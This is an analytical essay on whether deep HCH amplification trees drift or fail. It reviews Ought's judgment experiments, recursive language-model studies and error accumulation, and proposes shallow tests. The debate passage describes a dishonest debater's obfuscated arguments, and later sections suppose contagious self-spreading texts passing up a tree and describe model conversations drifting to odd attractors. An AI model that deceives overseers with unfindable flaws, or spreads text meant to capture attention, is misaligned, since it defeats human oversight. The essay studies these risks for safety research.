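Ought collected 2,722 judgments. For each depth, the table shows the results with the settings that got the most true claims accepted while keeping at least 80% of the accepted claims true.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
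|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 28 of 51 (55%) |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 34 of 49 (69%) |

Depth 2 produced one more correct verdict than depth 1. Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and two other settings gave accuracies of 55% and 59%, not much better than rejecting every claim. The judges at the top of the depth-2 trees could also read somewhat more text than the depth-1 judges, so even a clear improvement might not have come from the extra level. Ought acknowledged all of this and called the analysis exploratory.

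With one typical setting, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Together they sounded convincing, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The rebutting expert could respond only with quotes, which can't show that evidence is missing.

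Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer may show that a film is good through two paragraphs of description without saying so, and a few short quotes don't convey that judgment. A Hugh who receives short summaries from his copies could have the same problem, since the evidence may be spread across the whole text.

The judges also didn't have to split the questions themselves, because an expert who knew the whole review did it for them. The experiment therefore tested how well answers to subquestions combine, but not whether questions keep their meaning when they are split.

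### What a failed exercise can show

John Wentworth and his critics disagree about how much to learn from exercises like these. He sees disappointing results as further evidence for his view that hard problems rarely split well into parts, in which case adding more copies of the same person won't help much.

One researcher who was more hopeful about amplification said he wouldn't expect a small number of people to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. He didn't think Ought expected this either, since it planned to use much larger trees and possibly machine learning to help with the splitting. He thought Ought was looking for experiments whose success would support a safety argument, rather than experiments whose failure would refute the approach. This is a fair defence against the relay result, but if no failure of a small tree counts against deep trees, small trees can't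 provide much reassurance about deep ones unless they succeed.

Another critic questioned Wentworth's comparison of HCH to a bureaucracy, arguing that economic theories of why firms are inefficient mostly depend on people having different interests, whereas copies of one person would share theirs. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups where about 20 people wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems. The relay gives him some support, because the handovers went badly even though the players had no obvious reason to work against each other. The critic also asked why unlimited free labour wouldn't solve such problems, which the relay can't answer because it had only a few dozen volunteers working for ten minutes each.

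Small experiments can barely test another of Wentworth's worries. Like Christiano, he feared contagious answers, such as a reply from far down the tree saying that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If one node in a million wrote such a message, a tree with 11 billion nodes would contain about 11,000 of them competing for attention. Ought's depth-2 trees had 207 steps in total, so at that rate the chance of seeing one would have been about 0.02%.

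### Language models that call themselves

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) built a system that lets a model split its own task. The system stores a long input in a programming environment instead of showing it to the model. The model sees only basic information about the input, such as its length and how it begins, and writes code to inspect parts of it. The code can also send any part to another copy of the model with a question. The model's code therefore sets the branching factor, and a loop can make thousands of calls.

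At depth 0 the model has the programming environment but can't call copies of itself. At depth 1 it can call copies, but they only answer. At depth 2 each copy gets its own environment and can call further copies. Each copy sees only what its parent passes it, much as a Hugh sees only the one question he receives.

The January 2026 version of the paper covers depths 0 and 1, and a later revision adds depths 2 and 3. The table shows percentage scores for Qwen3-Coder, a large open model. The last row is a simple average of the four task scores.

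| Task | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a collection of code | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Classifying nearly every entry in a list and combining the results (OOLONG) | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| The same with pairs of entries (OOLONG-Pairs) | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Average | 43.2 | 43.0 | 41.8 | 41.5 |

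The average hardly changes because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. The research score rose by 23 points from depth 1 to depth 2, while the OOLONG score fell by 22. There were only 50 OOLONG tasks, so chance alone could easily explain the OOLONG score's partial recovery at depth 3, but probably not the whole fall.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower averages at greater depths to Qwen's frequent programming errors, which can now occur in the copies as well. This is plausible, but Qwen made large gains on the research questions, so the errors can't be equally harmful everywhere. GPT-5 made fewer errors, and its deeper versions outperformed every other method on OOLONG-Pairs. In those experiments, a stronger model was at the top and the smaller GPT-5 mini handled the calls, so the nodes weren't identical, unlike those in HCH.

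How the model splits a problem may matter more than how deep it goes. Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 a set of long reasoning problems made of interdependent parts. On the mathematics problems it scored 26.0% by itself, 5.6% with depth-1 recursion, and 32.0% when the instructions also included hints on how to divide the problem. On the computer science problems the corresponding scores were 40.4%, 11.0% and 46.0%. But recursion without hints helped greatly in logic and chess. The mathematics and computer science results show that a bad split can be worse than none, and they support Wentworth's claim that good ways of splitting problems are scarce, at least for some subjects.

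### A replication that found "overthinking"

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, ran the same system with two other open models on two tasks, OOLONG and S-NIAH. The S-NIAH task is to find a single fact in a long text. The table shows the scores as percentages.

| Model and task | No recursion | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, finding a fact | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Kimi K2, finding a fact | 100 | 90 | 90 |
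| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60 | 55 |

Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models overthink. But each score comes from a single run on 20 questions, so DeepSeek's fall from 85 to 70 means it got 14 questions right instead of 17. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 45% of the time. The fall from 100 to 70 is harder to attribute to chance, but it compares depth 2 with no recursion.

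DeepSeek's apparent gain on OOLONG is also misleading. Wang notes in an appendix that an early run without recursion scored zero because the model found the answers but formatted them incorrectly, so recursion may have improved the formatting more than the reasoning.

One failure looks very much like drift. The task was to find the "special magic numbers for unknown" mentioned in a text. At depth 2, DeepSeek returned 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which had nothing to do with the text. Wang attributes the error to deep recursion, which made the model lose track of its input. This is only one case, but it matches what the theory of iterated learning would predict, which is that a reader given a question without its context falls back on prior beliefs.

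Kimi sometimes returned a line of code instead of an answer, and DeepSeek kept checking results it already had. The average time to find a fact rose from 3.6 seconds without recursion to 344.5 seconds at depth 2.

### When deeper trees get harder problems

The research group EleutherAI ran an older experiment in which GPT-3 split arithmetic problems and combined the results in separate calls. The problems used a series of functions, each defined in terms of two values of the one before. To find a value of h, for example, the model needed two values of g, and each of those needed two values of f, so the branching factor was 2. With splitting, accuracy was 22.0% at depth 1, 5.7% at depth 2 and 0.9% at depth 3. When GPT-3 answered directly, it scored 2.8%, 0.6% and 0.0% at the same depths.

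Deeper trees were solving harder problems, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to depth alone. Both the tree and the single model did worse at depth 2 than at depth 1, but splitting improved accuracy by a factor of about 8 at depth 1 and more than 9 at depth 2.

Three of the published examples that taught GPT-3 to combine results also seem to contain mistakes. One states that f(5) is 5 but then uses 44 for f(5) in the calculation, and the other two have the same kind of inconsistency. If GPT-3 was given these examples as published, they taught it to ignore some of the answers to its subquestions, so the experiment may underestimate what it could do.

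No published experiment appears to run a model-based HCH tree on the same open-ended questions at several depths and measure how the answers drift. Zhang and colleagues come closest, because they vary the depth on fixed tasks. But they set only the maximum depth a model may use, their tasks have known answers, and the copies can work from passages of the original text. Those passages can help limit drift, and a Hugh answering a question about political economy might not have anything similar.

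Deeper trees have theoretical advantages despite these problems. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study a model that can call itself with a subquestion and gets back only the answer. They prove that if each copy can see up to S tokens of text, where S is at least the length of the input, the system can solve any problem that takes up to about 2^S steps, ignoring constant factors in the exponent. A depth of 1 already matches the best possible system that manages a single text, for example by summarizing it as it goes, and greater depth lets the model solve more problems.

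The theorem assumes that the copies never make mistakes, and it may require a depth that grows exponentially. If each node on a path of a million levels were 99.99% reliable and nothing corrected its mistakes, the chance that all of them succeeded would be about 4 in 10^44. The basic version also solves repeated subquestions from scratch each time, like Vaniver's tree that keeps proving the same lemma.

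### A million correct steps

Error correction can make a process of that length work when the task is simple enough. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves.

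The researchers had each call to the model make just one move. The model received the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, and it returned a move and the resulting position. They sampled repeatedly until one reply had three more votes than any other. They discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format instead of repairing them, because such replies were a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

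If a reply is right with probability p and all the wrong replies agree, a vote that requires a lead of k picks the right one with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose each reply is wrong 0.2% of the time. Without voting, the chance of a perfect run is essentially zero. With voting at k = 3, the chance of error per move is about 8 in a billion, and the whole run succeeds more than 99% of the time.

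Voting works only if the model is usually right at every step. If the model got one move wrong 60% of the time, voting would get that move right only 23% of the time, and most runs would fail there.

The puzzle is also easy in ways that most questions aren't. The experimenters supplied the rule, so the model didn't have to work out how to divide the problem. Each step has one correct reply, so correct replies match and their votes add up. A position is short and exact, so one call can pass it to the next without losing anything important. No call has to judge whether its step still serves the original purpose. The experiment is good evidence that length alone doesn't make a process fail, but it provides little evidence about whether a deep tree could divide an unfamiliar problem.

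### Mistakes that stay in view

Another advantage of small calls is that the model can't see its earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, showed that seeing such mistakes can cause new ones. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On every turn, the model had to look up the numbers for some given words and add them to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so a wrong answer meant the model had failed to carry out a simple instruction.

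To isolate the effect of earlier mistakes, researchers edited the model's history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured its accuracy on a later turn. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made a new one. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason at length before answering mostly avoided it.

This matters because small differences in accuracy per step have large effects over a long task. If a model is right with probability p at each step and can't recover from errors, the number of steps it can complete half of the time is

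ln(½)/ln(p).

This gives 69 steps for a model that is 99% accurate and 693 for one that is 99.9% accurate. A model whose accuracy falls as errors accumulate will complete fewer steps.

Starting each node with a fresh context should prevent this effect, because no node has a long record of its own failures in its context. The million-step run is consistent with this, although voting also removed the mistakes. But a fresh context doesn't protect a node from a wrong answer it receives as input. If a call in the Hanoi puzzle had started from the wrong position, it could have followed the rule perfectly and still been wrong.

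A Hugh with ten subanswers is an intermediate case. If three of them are careless, he might become more careless too, since they read like his own work. Sinha and colleagues didn't test this, but an experimenter could easily adapt their method to do so by giving a node a fixed number of wrong subanswers on unrelated points and checking whether it made more mistakes in its own part of the work.

Fresh contexts can also leave out information that a copy needs. The programmers in the relay spent much of their time working out what their predecessors had been doing, and DeepSeek's nuclear numbers suggest what can happen when a model has too little context. Yang and colleagues analyse a variant that shows every copy the original problem, and their theorem still holds for it. Each copy could then see the purpose of its work without seeing the other copies' errors, though a long original problem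 would use up space in every context.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Even a tree whose nodes all do careful work could accept a false conclusion. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. They were studying debate, a proposed safety method where two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human decides who is right. In experiments with human debaters, a dishonest debater could build a long argument in which no step looked clearly wrong. The honest debater might know the conclusion was false but be unable to say which step failed.

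Factoring gives an example. Mathematicians can prove that some very large numbers aren't prime without knowing any of their factors. Suppose N is the product of two unknown primes, and someone argues that N is prime. They split the possible factors up to its square root into a million ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor of N. Exactly one of these claims is false, but each range is far too large to search, so anyone who considers a single claim can reasonably give it a 99.9999% chance of being true.

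Ought's rule would accept this argument because every step is likely to be valid. Multiplying the probabilities would be better. If errors were independent, the chance that all million claims are true would be only about 37%, so Hugh would at least know not to rely on the conclusion. But the same calculation would also make him doubt many long arguments that are sound.

HCH has one advantage over debate here, which is that a tree can examine every step. A debate usually follows one disputed step at a time, so the honest side needs to know where to look. A tree that kept dividing the ranges until each contained a single number would find the factor, but for a 600-digit number this would take roughly 10^300 leaves. Any tree anyone could run would have to stop much earlier, with each node truthfully reporting that its range probably contains no factor.

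A person writing an honest answer is unlikely to produce an argument like this by accident. The risk is greater in the searches that worried Christiano, where nodes sift through many candidates. Keeping the arguments with no visible flaw favours sound ones, but also false ones whose flaws no Hugh can find.

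## Whether the findings carry over to deep trees

Nobody has observed a deep HCH tree drifting. The case for expecting it to drift is an argument from analogy with processes that people have run:

1. When a model repeatedly works on its own output, small biases grow.
2. A deep tree applies one human's judgment to the products of that same judgment.
3. Nothing in the tree removes the bias.
4. So the answers of a deep tree reflect an attractor more than they reflect the question.

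### How well the premises hold up

Premise 1 is true of some properties and not of others. Copies of Claude Opus 4 turned to the same subject in 90–100% of their open-ended conversations, but Ko and Geiping's models didn't push their own opinions to extremes in neutral discussions. Some apparent growth is only a return to a starting preference, as when Bayesian learners go back to their prior and stay there. Such a return would be a problem in a tree even if Hugh's first impressions never became more extreme, because there would be little point in asking questions that all led back to them.

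Premise 2 is true almost by definition, but a tree repeats itself less exactly than the experiments do. Every link in a telephone chain does the same thing to a text, whereas each Hugh works on a different question, so his leanings may push the answer one way at one level and another way at the next. Suppose that each level shifts an answer by 0.05 units in the same direction for every question, plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 that depends on the question. After n levels, the common shift adds up to 0.05n and the random part has a standard deviation of 0.5√n, so the common shift overtakes that standard deviation after (0.5/0.05)², or 100, levels. If the task were the same every time and the random amount at each level had a standard deviation of only 0.1, this would take 4 levels. These numbers are invented, but they show how an experiment that repeats one task could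 reveal an attractor long before a tree with varied questions would.

Premise 3 is the weakest. It's nearly true of two copies talking with no outside input, but false of the million-step Towers of Hanoi run, where voting removed every error. The important question is whether a check depends on Hugh's own taste, as a check by a second Hugh does and one by a proof checker doesn't. A more defensible version would be that, on questions with no independent check, a tree adds to a shared bias faster than it removes it. Nobody has measured the return rate that would settle this. The alternative to a tree, one very long chain of reasoning, has a similar problem, since a mistake in it could also spread to the end, as Yang and colleagues point out.

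Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't quite follow. In most telephone chains, only the first person or model sees the original text. The Hugh at the top of a tree still has the original question when the answers come back, so his reply will at least be about it. An answer can also drift and still be correct. For example, a tree asked which of two bridges is safer might name the right one in needlessly gloomy prose.

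The premises support the narrower claim that if a leaning affects nearly every question, nothing independent checks it, and the tree is deep relative to how quickly the drift builds up, then the evidence that reaches the top Hugh will have a slant he can't easily see.

### What changes when a tree replaces a conversation

If a human replaces the model, the particular endpoints found in models become irrelevant. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after instruction-following training, and the trained versions had attractors at shorter, more difficult text. Hugh has had no such training, and there's no reason to expect him to drift toward candle emoji. But people have leanings too, such as the preference for straight lines that took over chains of human learners. Replacing the model with Hugh therefore removes most of the evidence about where a tree would drift, but the tree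 could still drift. If a developer used a model that imitates Hugh, the model's own leanings could also return.

Fresh contexts reduce the drift that comes from seeing earlier mistakes, but increase the drift that comes from questions changing unnoticed. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues found that a model kept working correctly for longer when it saw only its most recent turns. This helps only if nothing in the older turns still matters. *Analytica* (2026) describes a system that splits questions recursively, where each call reads one parent question and its K children, however deep the tree is. Keeping the whole tree in a single context would require space for about K^n items at n levels. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a finding that models which take a wrong turn in a conversation don't recover. A Hugh deep in the tree never sees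 the wrong turn, so reading it can't mislead him, but if it has already changed his question, he has no way to notice.

A definite question works against drift. Claude Opus 4 entered the bliss state in only about 13% of audits that gave it a task or a role. In the telephone chains, tighter instructions weakened the attractors. Perez and colleagues also found that, under the two tighter instructions, making a model's word choice more random strengthened the attractors, so freedom seems to strengthen them whether it comes from the instruction or from chance. Unfortunately, the questions that most need a deep tree are often loose. For example, "How much should we sacrifice for people who aren't born yet?" leaves a model almost as much room as an invitation to talk freely.

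A tree also lets its participants stop. Copies of Opus 4 that could leave a conversation did so after about seven turns, before the silence and emoji began. A Hugh stops once he has returned his answer, which probably rules out endpoints that come from being unable to end a conversation. But in a tree with a hundred levels, an answer still passes through a hundred readers, even if each of them stops promptly.

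Reading many subanswers instead of one partner's reduces random error but not a shared leaning. In the invented example, suppose each Hugh averages ten independent subanswers before adding his own shift. The scatter then levels off at about 0.53 units, and the common shift overtakes it after 11 levels instead of 100. The drift is no larger than in the chain, but the answers agree much more closely, so a wrong answer looks better supported.

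Choosing between subanswers can make a bias worse. Suppose Hugh is looking for somewhere to live, and his copies compare 1,024 neighbourhoods in pairs over ten rounds, always keeping the one they prefer. Their impression of each neighbourhood is its true quality plus an error caused by Hugh's weakness for pretty streets, and the two vary equally and independently. On average, the winner will be about 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical neighbourhood, and Hugh will overrate it by the same amount. Without the weakness, he would have found one 3.2 standard deviations above average.

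Leaves that can check facts or proofs are the strongest protection on this list, because the checks don't depend on Hugh's leanings, but they protect only what they check. This is enough in the chess tree, where the leaves are finished games and the rule for combining verdicts is exact. On a historical question, the leaves could confirm every date and quotation, but the Hughs above them would still decide which ones to mention. Most of the false claims that got past Ought's judges did so because evidence was missing.

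Finally, Hugh may know about the danger, and he could tell his copies to keep the original question in view and be suspicious of unusually moving answers. Such warnings have had mixed results with models. Forceful prompts eventually stopped the shop agents' talk of eternal transcendence. But when Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their own work, past errors still caused some new ones, and reasoning models overthought. Hugh would presumably use the advice more sensibly, but caution introduces its own bias, which also accumulates. If each Hugh rejects 5% of sound arguments because they seem too persuasive, a sound argument has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten levels, and the arguments that would have changed Hugh's mind are probably the most likely to be lost.

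### Questions can drift before anyone answers them

Most of the experiments measure changes in a process's outputs, but in a tree, questions are passed down before answers come back, and the questions can drift too. When DeepSeek answered a question about a text by giving the magic numbers of nuclear physics, the question had apparently lost its connection to the text on the way down.

Moral questions are especially vulnerable to drift. Suppose Hugh's mother has dementia and asks every morning where her husband is. He died last year, and Hugh wants to know whether to tell her. The table follows one path down the tree.

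| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| 0 | My mother has dementia and asks every morning where my father is. He died last year. Should I tell her the truth each time? |
| 1 | Is it wrong to lie to someone with dementia to spare her grief? |
| 2 | Does lying to people for their own good fail to respect them? |
| 3 | What does respecting a person require? |
| 4 | Is honesty part of respect, or only a means to it? |

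A thoughtful person might take any of these steps. Each makes the question more general because this Hugh likes principles. The mother forgets her husband's death by the next day, so every truthful answer is news to her. That fact may well decide the matter, but nobody from level 2 down knows it. The Hugh at level 4 could write an excellent essay on honesty, and the Hugh above him could conclude from it that respect requires the truth. The advice that reaches the top would then be to tell her every morning. If the first subquestion had been "How can I make my mother's mornings easier?", equally careful copies might have recommended the opposite.

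Unlike the Hughs in the middle, the Hugh at the top can still reject the advice, because he has seen his mother's face when she hears the news. If each rephrasing has a 90% chance of keeping the deciding fact, only about 35% of the questions ten levels down still contain it. With ten subquestions per node, about 90% of the nodes are leaves, so most of the work happens where the questions have changed the most. Not every leaf needs the fact, but once a question has lost it, the Hughs below can't restore it unless someone passes it to them separately.

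Passing down the full history may not be the best solution. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, models wrote down a running count and read it back at every step. Inserting blocks of extra text damaged the count far more than it damaged the processing at each step. A Hugh with a long history to read might likewise do his own piece of work well but lose track of what it was for. One sentence stating the purpose, which every Hugh copies word for word, might be safer.

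An arithmetic question keeps its meaning much better. Suppose Hugh wants to know how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5. He asks how many are multiples of 3 (333), of 5 (200) and of 15 (66). He subtracts the multiples of 15 because they were counted twice, and gets 333 + 200 − 66 = 467. The copy who counts the multiples of 15 doesn't need to know why Hugh wants them, and can rephrase the question as "What is 1,000 divided by 15, rounded down?" and still get 66.

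Hugh can also test how he split the problem. If he forgot to correct for double counting, he would get 533, but he could catch the mistake by trying the same method on the numbers from 1 to 15, where it gives 8 and counting by hand gives 7. The question about his mother has no small version with a known answer. Even the arithmetic question can go wrong at the top of the tree, since someone who takes "or" to mean "one but not both" will get 401.

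*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) shows mathematically that accuracy doesn't fall as an input gets longer if a single leaf can answer each subquestion and a program combines the results without error. If the combining step can fail, accuracy falls with every level. At 95% reliability per level, it drops to about 60% after ten levels. That decline is slow relative to input length, because ten levels of splitting in two can cover an input about a thousand times as long as one leaf can handle. For the question about Hugh's mother, though, every combining step is a moral judgment, and nobody knows how reliable those judgments are.

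### Lessons from simulating molecules

Chemists also have to predict long-run behaviour from short runs. A protein may take much longer to change shape than chemists can simulate in one run, so they run many short simulations and build a Markov state model from them. They sort the molecule's shapes into a limited number of states, count how often it moves between each pair of states in a fixed interval, and convert the counts into a table of probabilities. Applying the table repeatedly gives the share of time the molecule will eventually spend in each state. As *Identification of kinetic order parameters for non-equilibrium dynamics* (2018) explains, the method works only if the next state depends only on the current state, not on how the molecule got there.

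The two-state chain of good and bad answers is the simplest model of this kind. After two decades, specialists still disagree about best practice for such models. *LiveCoMS Roundtable* (Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) collects their separate opinions, and several of their warnings apply directly to trees.

### Extending a curve of accuracy by depth

The simplest shallow experiment would put the same questions to trees of depth 1, 2 and 3, then extend the resulting curve to deeper trees. Its weakness is that it assumes the curve keeps its shape. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025) reports that accuracy fell as problems became more deeply nested, but the fall wasn't strongly exponential, perhaps because errors at different steps were correlated. A forecast that compounded the same loss at every level would have been wrong.

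The curve might even change direction. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) presents a theory of reasoning in a single model, in which accuracy on problems with enough branches at each step rises with the depth of reasoning up to some best depth and then falls. If trees behave similarly, three rising points could come just before a decline.

For questions with no known answer, an experimenter can track the character of the answers instead. Perez and colleagues compared the texts at each generation with those from the first, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which estimates how likely it is that two samples would differ this much by chance. The differences mostly became clearer as the chains got longer. The same test could compare answers from trees of different depths. It would detect a change but not show whether Hugh would object to it, so someone would also have to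 ask him.

### Planting bad answers

As the two-state chain showed, planting a bad answer measures the return rate much better than starting from good ones. It also takes little compute. If Hugh corrects only one bad answer in 1,000, then 1,000 runs of a single node will produce one correction on average.

Chemists have the same reason to choose their starting points. In the *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, Vincent Voelz describes a protein that folds in about a microsecond but stays folded for about five milliseconds, 5,000 times as long. Someone who starts from the folded shape must simulate about five milliseconds, on average, to see it unfold once. One test in *Efficient estimation of rare-event kinetics* (2014) instead uses short simulations that start in a high-energy region that a molecule would rarely reach on its own.

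The assumption that all bad answers are equally easy to correct could fail. Suppose that good answers go bad 2% of the time at each level. Of these mistakes, 95% are careless, and the next Hugh corrects them half the time. The other 5% are persuasive, and the next Hugh corrects one in 1,000. An experimenter who plants typical mistakes will measure an average return rate of about 47.5%. The table compares the forecast from this average with what would happen.

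| Levels after planting | Bad answers, forecast | Bad answers, actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 18.8% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 9.2% |
| Limit | 4.0% | 50.9% |

Persuasive mistakes are rare at first, but they accumulate because they almost never disappear. In his contribution to the roundtable, Daniel Zuckerman makes the general point that the measured chance of moving between two broad states depends on which members of those states the data include.

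The standard safeguard is the Chapman–Kolmogorov test, which compares the model's predictions for longer intervals with direct observations. *Exploring the free energy gain of phase separation via Markov State Modeling* (2017) explains that a process with hidden memory can still seem to relax at the same speed over every interval, so checking for that isn't enough. In the example, noticing the gap at three levels would take about 2,000 runs. At ten levels it would be obvious, and a ten-level chain needs only ten nodes.

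An experimenter could also collect the answers that are still bad after three levels and plant them in new chains. Of these answers, 27% are persuasive, up from 5% at the start. Planting them would make persistent mistakes common enough to study. Aaron Dinner and Jonathan Weare similarly recommend concentrating molecular simulations where information is most needed.

In another contribution to Zuckerman and colleagues' roundtable, Giuseppe Giangreco and Amedeo Caflisch warn that when researchers rely entirely on runs that are too short, the long-run shares they compute usually stay close to the mix of states they sampled. The experimenter can check for this by planting different proportions of bad answers and seeing whether the forecast changes. None of these precautions helps with mistakes that occur only in deep trees, because nobody would have an example to plant.

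### Changing who sits at the nodes

An experiment could test the conclusion of the argument from analogy. Ten people could each supply the judgment for a set of small trees, all answering the same ten questions at several depths. The experimenter would then calculate how much of the variation in the answers at each depth comes from the person and how much from the question. If deep answers reflect a personal attractor more than the question, the person's share should grow with depth. Since people can't forget what they read at one node before working on the next, the first version would probably have to use language models instead.

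This test assumes that different people have different attractors. If everyone drifts to the same place, the person's share will stay small while answers to different questions become more alike, so the experimenter should measure that similarity too. Both the share and the similarity could start to rise only at depths greater than those tested.

Trees with mixed participants could show whether variety protects against drift, but it would be risky to predict their behaviour from trees with one participant. In Ko and Geiping's mixed debates, a model's endpoint moved toward its partner's, but it also moved sideways by an average of about 0.8 times the distance between the two models' usual endpoints. Some of the sideways movement was probably ordinary variation between debates. Even so, a mixed group won't necessarily end up between its members' usual endpoints.

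### Testing for text that copies itself

To test for the universal answer, plant a suspicious text among honest subanswers and measure the chance p that a reader passes it on. Some versions of the text should contain a request to spread them, and others should be interesting but contain no such request.

The danger depends on how many answers each Hugh reads. If a small share q of the answers at one level is contagious and each Hugh reads k of them, the share at the next level up is

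1 − (1 − pq)^k, or approximately kpq.

The share therefore grows whenever kp is greater than 1. With ten subanswers, a text that persuades one reader in five doubles its share at every level. If one leaf in a million produces such a text, the chance that it reaches the top of a tree of depth 10 is about 0.1%. If the text persuades half its readers, the chance is over 99%. Contagious questions are less of a threat because each Hugh reads only one question, so copying can't increase their share on the way down.

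A shallow test measures p well, but p may change in a deeper tree. A Hugh who finds the same idea in four of his ten subanswers may be more likely to believe it, although an alert one would be suspicious. Successive Hughs would also paraphrase the text, and the versions that reached the upper levels would be those they found hardest to leave out. A test that uses the experimenter's own text could therefore underestimate the rate for the texts a deep tree would produce.

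Finding out how often such texts appear unprompted is even harder. If none appear in N ordinary answers, the experimenter can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in N. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million answers.
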